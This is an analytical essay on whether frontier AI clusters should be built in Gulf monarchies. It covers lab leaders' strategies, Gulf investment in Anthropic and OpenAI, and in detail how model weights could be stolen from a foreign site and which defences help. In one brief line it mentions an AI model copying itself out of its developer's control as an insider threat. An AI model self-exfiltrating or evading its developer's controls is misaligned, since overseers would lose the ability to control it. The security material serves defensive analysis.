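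A host government usually gains leverage once a foreign company has sunk capital in the country. A company cannot take a mine home, for example, so the government can raise its demands after the mine is dug. Political scientists call this the "obsolescing bargain". AI clusters fit the pattern poorly, because IT equipment accounts for about 80% of the capital cost and operators have to replace it every few years, so the host keeps needing chips designed in America. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that Gulf compute will be commercially and technically aligned with American firms and will multiply US capacity.

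A host that expects to need more American chips has a good reason to behave well. That reason would be weaker if China could supply enough good chips, which it cannot do today. It would also no longer hold if the ruler believed that the chips already in the country would decide the outcome, which is the situation that worries Aschenbrenner.

The host's bargaining power also depends on its share of the world's compute. At 5%, a Gulf state needs the United States much more than the United States needs its data centres, but at 25% it could bargain on more equal terms. The comparison with oil is therefore a better argument for limiting the Gulf's share than for keeping every cluster out.

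### How have Aschenbrenner's predictions held up?

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Middle Eastern autocrats were offering "boundless power and giant clusters" in return for a seat at the table. The agreements of May 2025 confirmed this. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that he had expected the US government to tighten export controls and take charge of the leading AI companies, but it loosened the controls and approved chip sales to the Gulf.

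He also feared that American rules would drive the most important clusters to the Middle East, but so far this has not happened. He repeated a rumour that someone was building a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s. It would now rank second in the world by computing power, but the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all American. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, though a site that big would be hard to miss. He forecast that the largest cluster in 2026 would have about 1 GW of power and a million H100-equivalents, which was close but slightly low.

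Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed powering the clusters with American natural gas. He told Dwarkesh Patel that some people in the industry believed only autocracies could build fast enough, and he compared them to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1961 still expected the Soviet economy to outgrow America's. In *Situational Awareness*, he calculated that even a 100 GW cluster would need only about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year.

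That figure looks too low. The Center on Global Energy Policy's estimate for Abu Dhabi implies 20 billion cubic feet of gas a day for 100 GW. Supplying that would take 2,000 wells and about 17 months of drilling at the output per well that Aschenbrenner assumes. The mistake hardly affects his argument, because he was describing a cluster for 2030.

Turbine supply has been a bigger obstacle than gas supply. Aschenbrenner thought companies could build efficient gas plants in about two years, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports waits of up to six years for the largest turbines. Developers have still turned to gas. Meta has ordered ten gas plants for its planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and by May 2026 the United States had more than 250 GW of new gas capacity in planning or construction.

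His warnings about theft, seizure and pressure remain untested. No Gulf government is publicly known to have done any of these things to a frontier cluster, but the region's largest cluster has not started operating. Iran caused the first serious damage to data centres in the Gulf, a danger he did not include in his list of risks there.

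## What is the entente strategy, and do the lab leaders who back it keep to it?

Aschenbrenner had already left OpenAI when he warned against clusters in the Gulf, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI run companies that have to decide where to build and whose money to take. Both have argued publicly that democracies must lead in AI and have since made deals with Gulf monarchies. OpenAI plans to run its models in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic has taken investment from Abu Dhabi and Qatar.

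### How is the entente strategy supposed to work?

Amodei set out the strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is optimistic about how AI could improve health and reduce poverty. But Amodei sees no similar reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because it also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore thinks democracies will have to secure a good outcome themselves, and the entente strategy is his "current guess" at how.

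A coalition of democracies would first try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The lead would give it military superiority as a stick, and as a carrot it would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until even the worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

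He also hopes the strategy would change autocracies from within. The coalition could offer their citizens news and AI services that censors cannot block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

"Entente" is French for "understanding" and is best known as the name of the 1904 agreement between Britain and France, which was looser than a formal alliance. In a footnote, Amodei credits the strategy to a forthcoming paper of that name from RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the US military. The footnote still called the paper forthcoming in September 2026, and RAND does not appear to have published it. The main public source for the strategy is therefore a few paragraphs in which Amodei does not name the members, say how long a lead they need or discuss where their clusters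 should be located.

In *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, Anders Corr (2025) supports the strategy and explains how it might work on China. Beijing would get advanced AI goods and services only if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would push for democratic reforms. Corr wants the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force within months. He accepts that the plan depends on democracies having a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

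A ruler who reads the plan has a good reason to refuse the first offer, because the coalition means to break his censorship next. Amodei would presumably answer that refusing will hurt the ruler more and more. That pressure might work on a small country with few other partners, but China can develop its own AI, and Amodei himself expects chip restrictions to hold it back for a few years at most.

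The Gulf monarchies are not the adversaries Amodei has in mind, but to get the benefits they would have to support a campaign for democracy, which would threaten their own rule. The strategy also does not require building clusters there. Amodei compares the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 programme to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. But technology shared for civilian use can be diverted. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The coalition could share AI's benefits as medicines, or as access to models running elsewhere, and could stop if a partner broke its promises, whereas a cluster would remain in the partner's hands.

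Some critics reject the entente strategy altogether. A writer in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, finds Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and objects to giving the American military such power under the current president. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) attacks the phrase "scaling quickly" as a call for a race that both sides would lose.

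### How has Amodei's position changed?

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced it as a sequel to the 2024 essay. The newer essay is his only one up to June 2026 that deals directly with large data centres in non-democratic countries, and his advice on whether to build them is in a footnote. He sees some arguments for building them, especially if companies from democracies control the sites, because the extra capacity could help democracies compete with China. He thinks such data centres pose little risk unless they are very large. On balance, he advises caution about placing very large ones where institutional safeguards and the rule of law are weaker.

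This is a much milder view than Aschenbrenner's, but it is hard to apply because Amodei does not say how large "very large" is. He would probably accept the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, which is just under 1% of current American capacity, but probably not the full 5 GW. Developers add to a campus one building at a time, and each addition looks small beside what is already there, so a rule based on size needs a numerical limit.

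In the same essay, Amodei argues for a lead for much the same reason as Aschenbrenner, which is that democracies could "spend" it on developing powerful AI more carefully. He also ridicules the idea that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. Selling chips to China on those grounds, he writes, is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

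Four months later, Anthropic was more enthusiastic about exports, though not to China. Its policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and much of the world economy runs on American AI. In the second, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough. The paper estimates that the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months", so the first future would require a much longer lead within two years.

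Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI hardware and models, so that Chinese suppliers cannot establish themselves first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because Chinese developers compete with it, often at lower prices. That is a reason to check its claims about China, but it doesn't make them wrong.

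Two of these requests can conflict. An American cluster in a third country takes business from Huawei, but it also adds to the chips that Chinese companies might rent abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Current controls do not prevent this, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The paper does not say which governments should be allowed to host American infrastructure, nor does it mention the Gulf. Supporters of Stargate UAE could cite its passage on exports, while opponents could cite its passage on foreign data centres.

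Amodei described the coalition in most detail in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another against hostile AI and agree on compatible safety rules. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, which include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to bulk government purchases of personal data from private companies. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit less naturally aligned countries that were prepared to meet its standards.

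In 2024, a country was to earn its share of the entente's benefits by supporting the promotion of democracy, but in 2026 it has to limit its use of AI on its own people instead. A monarchy could meet that condition without holding elections, so the Gulf states could now join more easily, though the UAE would still have to give up much of its surveillance. The United States does not yet meet the condition either, since by Amodei's account its agencies can still legally buy personal data in bulk.

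A Gulf state that qualified could apparently buy as many chips as it wanted. That is hard to reconcile with the caution Amodei had advised five months earlier, and he does not discuss the conflict. Perhaps he would consider a monarchy's safeguards strong enough if it had real legal limits on surveillance. If so, he judges a host by how its government behaves and what restrains it, and elections matter only as one of those restraints.

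Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That is right on the main points, and the June essay is consistent with them too. Amodei has argued throughout that democracies should lead and that China should not get the best chips. His calls in late 2026 to slow AI development fit less well with "scaling quickly". He has never said publicly that no cluster should be located in the Gulf, so it is difficult to accuse him of breaking such a rule.

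### What is Altman's version?

Sam Altman made a similar case in a Washington Post article in July 2024, three months before Amodei's first essay. He wrote that there were only two possible futures: one in which the United States and its allies develop AI that spreads benefits widely, and one in which authoritarian states use AI to strengthen and extend their power.

Altman wanted a US-led coalition to protect models and data centres better against theft, build far more data centres and power plants, and set clear rules for exports and foreign investment. He also wanted it to create new international bodies for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He put more weight than Amodei on building and sharing, and less on denying technology to rivals. But in discussing export rules, he wrote that some chips, training data and code might be so sensitive that they had to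 stay in the United States.

Ten months later, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE. It was the first project in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps foreign governments build data centres and bring ChatGPT to their citizens. OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it says includes giving people the freedom to choose how they use AI and preventing governments from using it to amass control.

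OpenAI said it was building in Abu Dhabi partly because the site could serve the region within 2,000 miles, which holds up to half the world's population, and because the UAE had agreed to invest in American AI infrastructure. The company also stressed that it was coordinating with the US government, and it presented American AI as an alternative to systems built by authoritarian states. OpenAI has a clear commercial interest, because it needs more computing power than it can easily get at home and the Emiratis have money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, owns shares in OpenAI and was an original funder of Stargate, the company's data centre programme in the United States.

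Aschenbrenner's objections apply directly to this project. The label is also open to objection, because the programme is billed as a way to keep governments from amassing control through AI, yet its first partner is a state where the same man oversees the intelligence services and controls the company building the campus. Altman dismissed similar criticism of the Trump administration's Gulf agreements in May 2025, calling the critics naive.

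OpenAI's best defence is that its definition of "democratic AI" describes the product, not the country that hosts it. ChatGPT can give an Emirati student the same answer as a student in Ohio, and a country that cannot get American models may turn to Chinese ones that censor more. That is a fair argument for selling access to ChatGPT in the UAE, but OpenAI could do that from servers elsewhere. The need for power and capital explains why a gigawatt of chips has to be in Abu Dhabi, and those are business reasons that have little to do with democracy.

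Altman has mostly kept to what he wrote, but only because his article was so vague. The project can be consistent with it if "allied nations" includes friendly autocracies, though the two futures he describes leave no obvious place for a country that is both an American partner and an autocracy. The sentence about sensitive code also commits him to very little, because he never said whether the weights of OpenAI's best models count as sensitive code.

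### Why did Anthropic take Gulf money?

Anthropic used to be more selective about its investors. According to The American Bazaar, CNBC reported that the company declined Saudi money because of national security concerns. But Abu Dhabi became a shareholder in 2024, when a company owned by its sovereign fund Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic raised no capital from the sale.

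In May 2025, Altman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined President Trump at a meeting with the Saudi crown prince, while Anthropic's leaders stayed away. Two months later, WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money, according to *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* (2025).

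Amodei admitted that the investment would enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts this with his earlier insistence that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

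The memo's argument depends on the difference between owning part of a company and hosting its machines. Amodei explained that he opposed large training clusters in the Middle East and chip sales to China because authoritarian governments could use the AI supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He argued that a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" would give them no part of that supply chain. He did see a risk that investors would gain soft power, because a company that hopes for more money in a later round finds it harder to refuse their requests. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and refusing any concessions that investors asked for.

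He also expected accusations of hypocrisy. He answered that one can consistently want a rule that binds everyone and, once the rule has failed, reluctantly do what competitors are doing. He argued that Anthropic had tried and failed to prevent a race for Gulf money, and that other companies now seemed comfortable training their largest models in the Gulf.

That reply is logically sound. Someone who campaigns for a higher tax is not a hypocrite for paying only the current rate. But if a failed rule excuses taking the money, OpenAI could use the same argument to justify a cluster. Anthropic therefore needs its other argument, that investment is less dangerous than hosting.

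Gulf funds soon invested in Anthropic. In September 2025, the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, joined a $13 billion funding round that valued the company at $183 billion. In February 2026, MGX co-led a $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation, and the Qatari fund also took part. Anthropic did not disclose in its announcements how much each fund invested. The two rounds together sold less than 15% of the company, and dozens of other investors took part, so the Gulf funds must have bought much less than that.

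### Is investing in an AI company really different from hosting its cluster?

The distinction holds well for two of Aschenbrenner's three dangers, theft and seizure. A minority shareholder has no access to the machines, so he cannot copy the weights from them, and he cannot lock the company out of its own building. If Anthropic spends Gulf capital on chips in Indiana, those chips are still under American law.

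His third danger, influence, is harder to rule out, but investors and hosts have the most of it at different times. Investors have the most before they pay. Once they have bought newly issued shares, they can't ask the company for their money back. They can only threaten to stay out of the next round, and a company that already has enough money can ignore that threat. A host has the most influence after the company has built there, because the company then depends on it for the electricity to run a gigawatt of chips.

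The two kinds of influence can still combine, especially in Abu Dhabi. G42 was one of MGX's founding partners, and both answer to Sheikh Tahnoun. He could offer a lab both money and land, or hint that the money depends on accepting the land. In the memo, Amodei worried that the largest investments might be hard to get without agreeing to other things.

There is no public evidence that Gulf shareholders have changed what Anthropic says or does. The memo mentioned opposing large clusters in the Middle East, the January essay only advised caution, and the May paper left the region out. These differences could look suspicious, but people often write more bluntly to colleagues than to the public, and the May paper was about China. Amodei also published his warning about very large data centres only weeks before Anthropic announced MGX's investment, which a company desperate to please an investor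 would not do.

Another objection is that the profits strengthen autocrats, who can spend them on surveillance or their own AI. Amodei conceded the first point when he wrote about enriching dictators. The effect is probably small, because these governments are already rich. Qatar's fund alone manages roughly half a trillion dollars, and if Anthropic had refused its money, the fund would have invested it elsewhere, quite possibly in a competitor.

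The main limit of the distinction between taking Gulf money and building in the Gulf is that money and sites solve different problems. At the expected price of Abu Dhabi's first gigawatt, the $100 billion Amodei mentioned would pay for about 2.6 GW anywhere in the world. If American companies are mainly short of capital, they can take the Gulf's money, build in a democracy and avoid most of the dangers Aschenbrenner describes. If they are mainly short of electricity and permits, more money will help much less, and a company that refuses to build in the Gulf may end up with less compute than one that does.

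## How could model weights be stolen from a cluster abroad, and can it be prevented?

Aschenbrenner feared that a Gulf government could steal model weights from a cluster it hosted because, unlike an investor, it would have the machines on its own soil. The company might never learn of the theft, since it would still have its own copy of the weights. But weights could also be stolen from a cluster in Virginia, because American AI companies are poorly protected against foreign intelligence services at home. The case against a cluster in Abu Dhabi therefore depends on how much it would add to the existing risk.

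### Why every site needs a full copy

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each about four characters of English. To produce each token, the chips read a large share of the model's weights from their own memory, which happens dozens of times a second for each conversation. Fetching the weights from another continent each time would be far too slow, so every site that runs the model needs a full copy.

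Encryption protects that copy while it sits on a disk or travels through a cable. But chips cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so they must decrypt the weights before using them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes a chip's computing cores an attractive target for physical attack. There are ways to compute on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

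### How RAND grades attackers and defences

Most people in this debate use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) to match each one. A company at SL3 can probably stop the third class of attacker but not the fourth. The report also identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company that worked on the report with RAND.

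| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
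| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nobody has replaced this scale, and later work mostly builds on it. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of their standard, from March 2026, covers what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings and chip design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques behind the models. These are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation.

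NIST, the US government's standards agency, has published a first draft of security standards for AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Existing standards leave gaps that matter for a site abroad. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, found that outside classified facilities they rarely include enough protection against emanations, the faint signals that leak from electronic equipment.

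### Where the labs stand in 2026

Citing two people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems (both the story and the reply are summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

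That is a fair complaint about the method, but Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring. According to Faisal, the company's current safeguards, as described in its August risk report, are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them. So the dispute is about whether the companies have fully reached SL3, and nobody in it suggests that they could reliably stop China.

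Progress seems to have been slow. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies have since hired from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

Meanwhile, attackers are getting better tools. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September someone in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT. RAND measured attackers by their people and money, but ten people with good AI agents may now be able to do what took a hundred in 2024. Defenders can use the same agents to find flaws first, but a company that keeps its 2024 defences is probably less safe than it was then.

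### Which risks exist everywhere?

Hackers can attack over a network from anywhere. If a server in Abu Dhabi and one in Virginia belong to the same company and use the same software, a Chinese hacker who finds a flaw can probably exploit it in both. Once he has access to the company's internal systems, he may not need to know where the chips are.

Insiders are also a problem at home. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer in California, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury later convicted him. Thiergart and colleagues also describe a newer kind of insider, an AI model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's control.

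The supply chain is the third common weakness. Nearly all data centres use parts from many countries, and someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass every later protection. This risk exists wherever the chip is installed, although a longer journey gives more people a chance to tamper with it.

### What could a hostile host add?

A foreign spy who wants to open a server in Virginia has to get past the guards and avoid the police. In Abu Dhabi, the host government commands the police, and a company close to it is constructing the buildings. The government would know where every cable runs and could work without hurrying. Because developers add to a campus one hall at a time, construction workers would also be next to running machines for years.

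A host government could use its laws to order a technician to cooperate and forbid him to tell his employer. Most private-sector workers in the UAE are migrants who need the government's permission to stay, so a threat to cancel a visa might be enough to make one comply. The government could also stop an American engineer from leaving the country. The United States can compel people too, and an American developer is subject to its law wherever the servers are, so building in the Gulf adds a second government with that power.

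A host state that controls the utilities can cite a fault in the electricity supply as a plausible reason to send technicians into a restricted area. It can also record everything that passes through its telecom network. Encryption should make those recordings useless, but the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems. According to Faisal, the agency also said that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. A host that recorded the weights as they were sent to the cluster might eventually be able to read them, although the model could be out of date by then.

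Finally, the host controls the border, so its customs officers could delay a shipment of chips, open it, or inspect a failed part on its way back for repair. An operator can destroy failed parts on site, but it still has to import new ones.

A host government could help steal a model it doesn't want for itself if another government pressured or paid it. The UAE has experience with sophisticated hacking. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges over hacking work for an Emirati company. But the country's rulers would need to be confident they could keep a theft secret, or think one model was worth losing their supply of American chips.

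### Encryption on the chip

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until it is inside the chip and prevents the rest of the server from reading it. Before sending the key that decrypts the weights, a developer in California can have the chip prove its identity and show which software it is running. If this worked perfectly, even a host that owned the whole building would see only encrypted data.

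It does not work that well yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial manufacturers do not design against physical attacks. Physical attacks are the kind a host is best placed to carry out. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities in AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Such features take years to design into a chip, so the chips going into the first halls in Abu Dhabi are unlikely to have them all.

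Software can make theft harder. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes disguising how the weights are arranged in chip memory. This helps against a thief who gets a raw copy of the memory, but it is weaker than encryption because the running system must be able to find the weights.

### Tamper evidence

Seals and sensors can reveal that someone has opened a machine, and a chip can erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. The draft SL5 standard includes both, along with inspections of important hardware before use and periodically afterwards.

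An alarm helps only if someone trustworthy responds to it. Thiergart and colleagues adapt American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, which require guards to respond within five minutes if material is lying open and within 15 if it is locked away. In Abu Dhabi, American guards might keep out a thief, but they could not hold off the Emirati police for long. A broken seal would at least show the developer what had happened, so the host could not count on keeping the theft secret.

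### Vetted staff

Under the draft standard, only people with the highest of five clearances may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights, so bribing one technician would not be enough to steal them.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to stop a major state, and suggest that government help may be necessary. Vetting is even harder abroad when the host government is the suspected thief, because it may control some of the police records, former employers and public registers that background checks rely on. An operator could fly in only cleared Americans, at considerable expense, but they would still be subject to Emirati law. Two-person rules also work only if the two people are independent, and a government can put pressure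 on both.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also install hardware that limits how much data leaves the site per second, so that sending out stolen weights would take impractically long. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, would take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table gives the time needed to send that file, first in full and then compressed to a tenth of its size.

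| Outgoing speed | 1 TB | 0.1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9 days |

At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the model in about 13 minutes, before most security teams could respond. The same theft would take three months at one megabit per second, which would give them much longer to notice it. The second column matters because thieves commonly compress data before sending it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how much this helps someone stealing a language model. Compression may make the model slightly worse, but the copy could still be worth billions.

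Outgoing data is hard to limit tightly because a commercial site has to send out a lot of it. If each conversation receives 50 tokens a second, a limit of 1 Mbit/s allows about 600 conversations at once, far too few for a campus meant to serve much of Asia and Africa. A million simultaneous conversations need about 1.6 Gbit/s. A thief who could hide the weights in one per cent of that traffic could extract all of them in about six days.

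Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, and watching for unusual traffic. But the network in their draft has no outside connections, because they designed it for development, training and use within a company. A site serving ChatGPT to the public could not meet that requirement. The limit also does not prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

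RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for running models at SL5, which the researchers think builders could start on today with proven technology. It uses one-way data links and simple components whose correctness engineers can prove mathematically. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government could use one to run a few sensitive models, but the design is poorly suited to a gigawatt of commercial capacity abroad.

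### Keeping the best models at home

The surest way to prevent theft from a cluster abroad is not to send the weights there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses confining a model to a few physical locations, which would also make the model easier to monitor. A developer could keep its newest models in the United States and serve older or smaller ones from Abu Dhabi.

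How old the models would have to be depends on how capable the freely available ones are. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year at hacking. If the gap is similar for other dangerous abilities, a thief would gain little by stealing a model older than that. The rule would cost the developer some revenue, since customers pay most for the newest models, but the loss would be smaller for routine work, where an older model is often good enough.

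This defence works even if every security measure at the cluster fails, but commercial pressure could undermine it. A company with a gigawatt of new chips in Abu Dhabi and a shortage at home will be tempted to load its best model there, and the host may ask it to.

### Is a training site riskier than an inference site?

A training site holds more worth stealing. The model there may be months from release, and a thief might also get the training code, research notes and results of failed experiments. With those, the thief could build the next model as well as run this one. The weights alone can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

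Weights are usually easier to steal from inference sites than from training sites. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to happen in tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while companies spread inference over rented chips and shared data centres in many places. The weights at an inference site also stay the same for millions of requests, so a thief has time to copy them slowly. And an inference site has to be connected to its customers, whereas a training site can be almost closed to outside connections.

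This supports the common advice to keep training at home and allow some inference abroad, but that advice depends on which model the foreign site runs. If a developer loads the same model everywhere on release day, a thief will choose the weakest inference site. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which would use its most valuable model for its own research rather than to serve customers. Such a company could keep that model out of the Gulf without giving up any sales there.

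### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment with contributors from many countries, found no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems.

The cases closest to theft from a cluster abroad are leaks and misuse of access. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. This leak is more relevant to hosting abroad than most cyberattacks are, because it involved no hacking, only someone outside the company who had a copy of the weights. In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got unauthorised access to several of its models. The Next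 Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could use the powerful Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they did not get its weights.

Chinese companies have also found a way to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In September, American security agencies said that six of them had used large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation requires only access to the service, so the location of the servers makes no difference. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, so there is still a reason to steal the weights.

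The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety. A company may not notice that someone has copied a file, and if it does, it has good reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence service that stole a model would also be unlikely to announce it. There is even less evidence about the Gulf, because its largest cluster is not yet running.

### How much does Abu Dhabi add to Virginia?

A developer that puts model weights in an Abu Dhabi cluster still has a copy in Virginia, with all the risks there, and adds a second copy with risks of its own. The second site therefore adds risk even if, as defenders of Gulf clusters can argue to show that it makes little difference, China could probably steal the weights from an American lab at home.

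Nobody has measured these risks, but made-up numbers show how they combine. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that someone steals a model from its developer at home, and an independent 5% chance that the host's special powers lead to a theft in Abu Dhabi. The total risk is then 24%. If the developer improved its security enough to cut the risk at home to 1%, the total would be about 6%. Adding the foreign site raises the risk by a fifth in the first case and makes it about six times as high in the second.

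But the foreign site adds nearly the same risk in both cases, four percentage points in the first and five in the second. Poor security at home therefore makes the Gulf site look less important but barely reduces the risk it adds. The defenders' argument succeeds only if theft at home is almost certain. If the chance of theft at home were 90%, the foreign site would add just half a point, and fixing security at home would be more urgent than deciding where to put the next cluster.

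The 5% is the least certain number, because it depends on how much the host needs American chips and how decisive its rulers think the stolen model would be. A theft would also be harder to investigate in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia, where the FBI can seize equipment and question witnesses without needing permission from the government it suspects.

The UAE or China could also attack the same company in Virginia, which today may well be easier than a secret operation at a heavily watched campus abroad. So a site in Abu Dhabi probably adds modestly to the risk for current models, provided that Americans run it and control who touches the machines. That would change if AI companies reached SL4 or SL5 in the US, because a determined thief would then target the foreign site instead. The companies expect to need that level of security for models that can automate AI research, and no available chip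 could protect the weights of such a model from a host with physical access.

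## Are the Gulf states reliable allies of the United States?

Whether a host government would steal a model depends on what its rulers want and what they could get away with. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said on a visit to Riyadh that there was "not a risk" of American technology falling into the wrong hands through "a friend like Saudi Arabia", according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. The Center replied that technology could leak even if the host didn't intend it, because advanced AI in the Gulf will attract China and others. Still, a friendly host would rule out the worst case, which is theft by the government that controls the local police.

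The Gulf states are US allies only in a loose sense. The United States has mutual defence treaties with Japan and the members of NATO, but not with any Gulf monarchy. The UAE is a "Major Defense Partner", while Saudi Arabia and Qatar are "major non-NATO allies". These titles make arms sales and joint training easier, but they don't oblige either side to defend the other.

### Why do defenders trust the Gulf states?

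The oldest argument for the Gulf states' reliability is military. The US Navy runs its Middle East operations from Bahrain, and the largest American air base in the region is Al Udeid in Qatar. bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* says that American forces need Saudi Arabia for basing, Kuwait for overflight, and Oman for overflight and naval logistics. Governments that grant this access have staked much of their own security on Washington. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American-backed data centres now quietly serve some of the purposes that bases used to serve, as the United States cuts its troop numbers in the region.

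But bases also protect the host, so hosting them is not much of a sacrifice. The host can still refuse permission for a particular mission, as Saudi Arabia did in May 2026.

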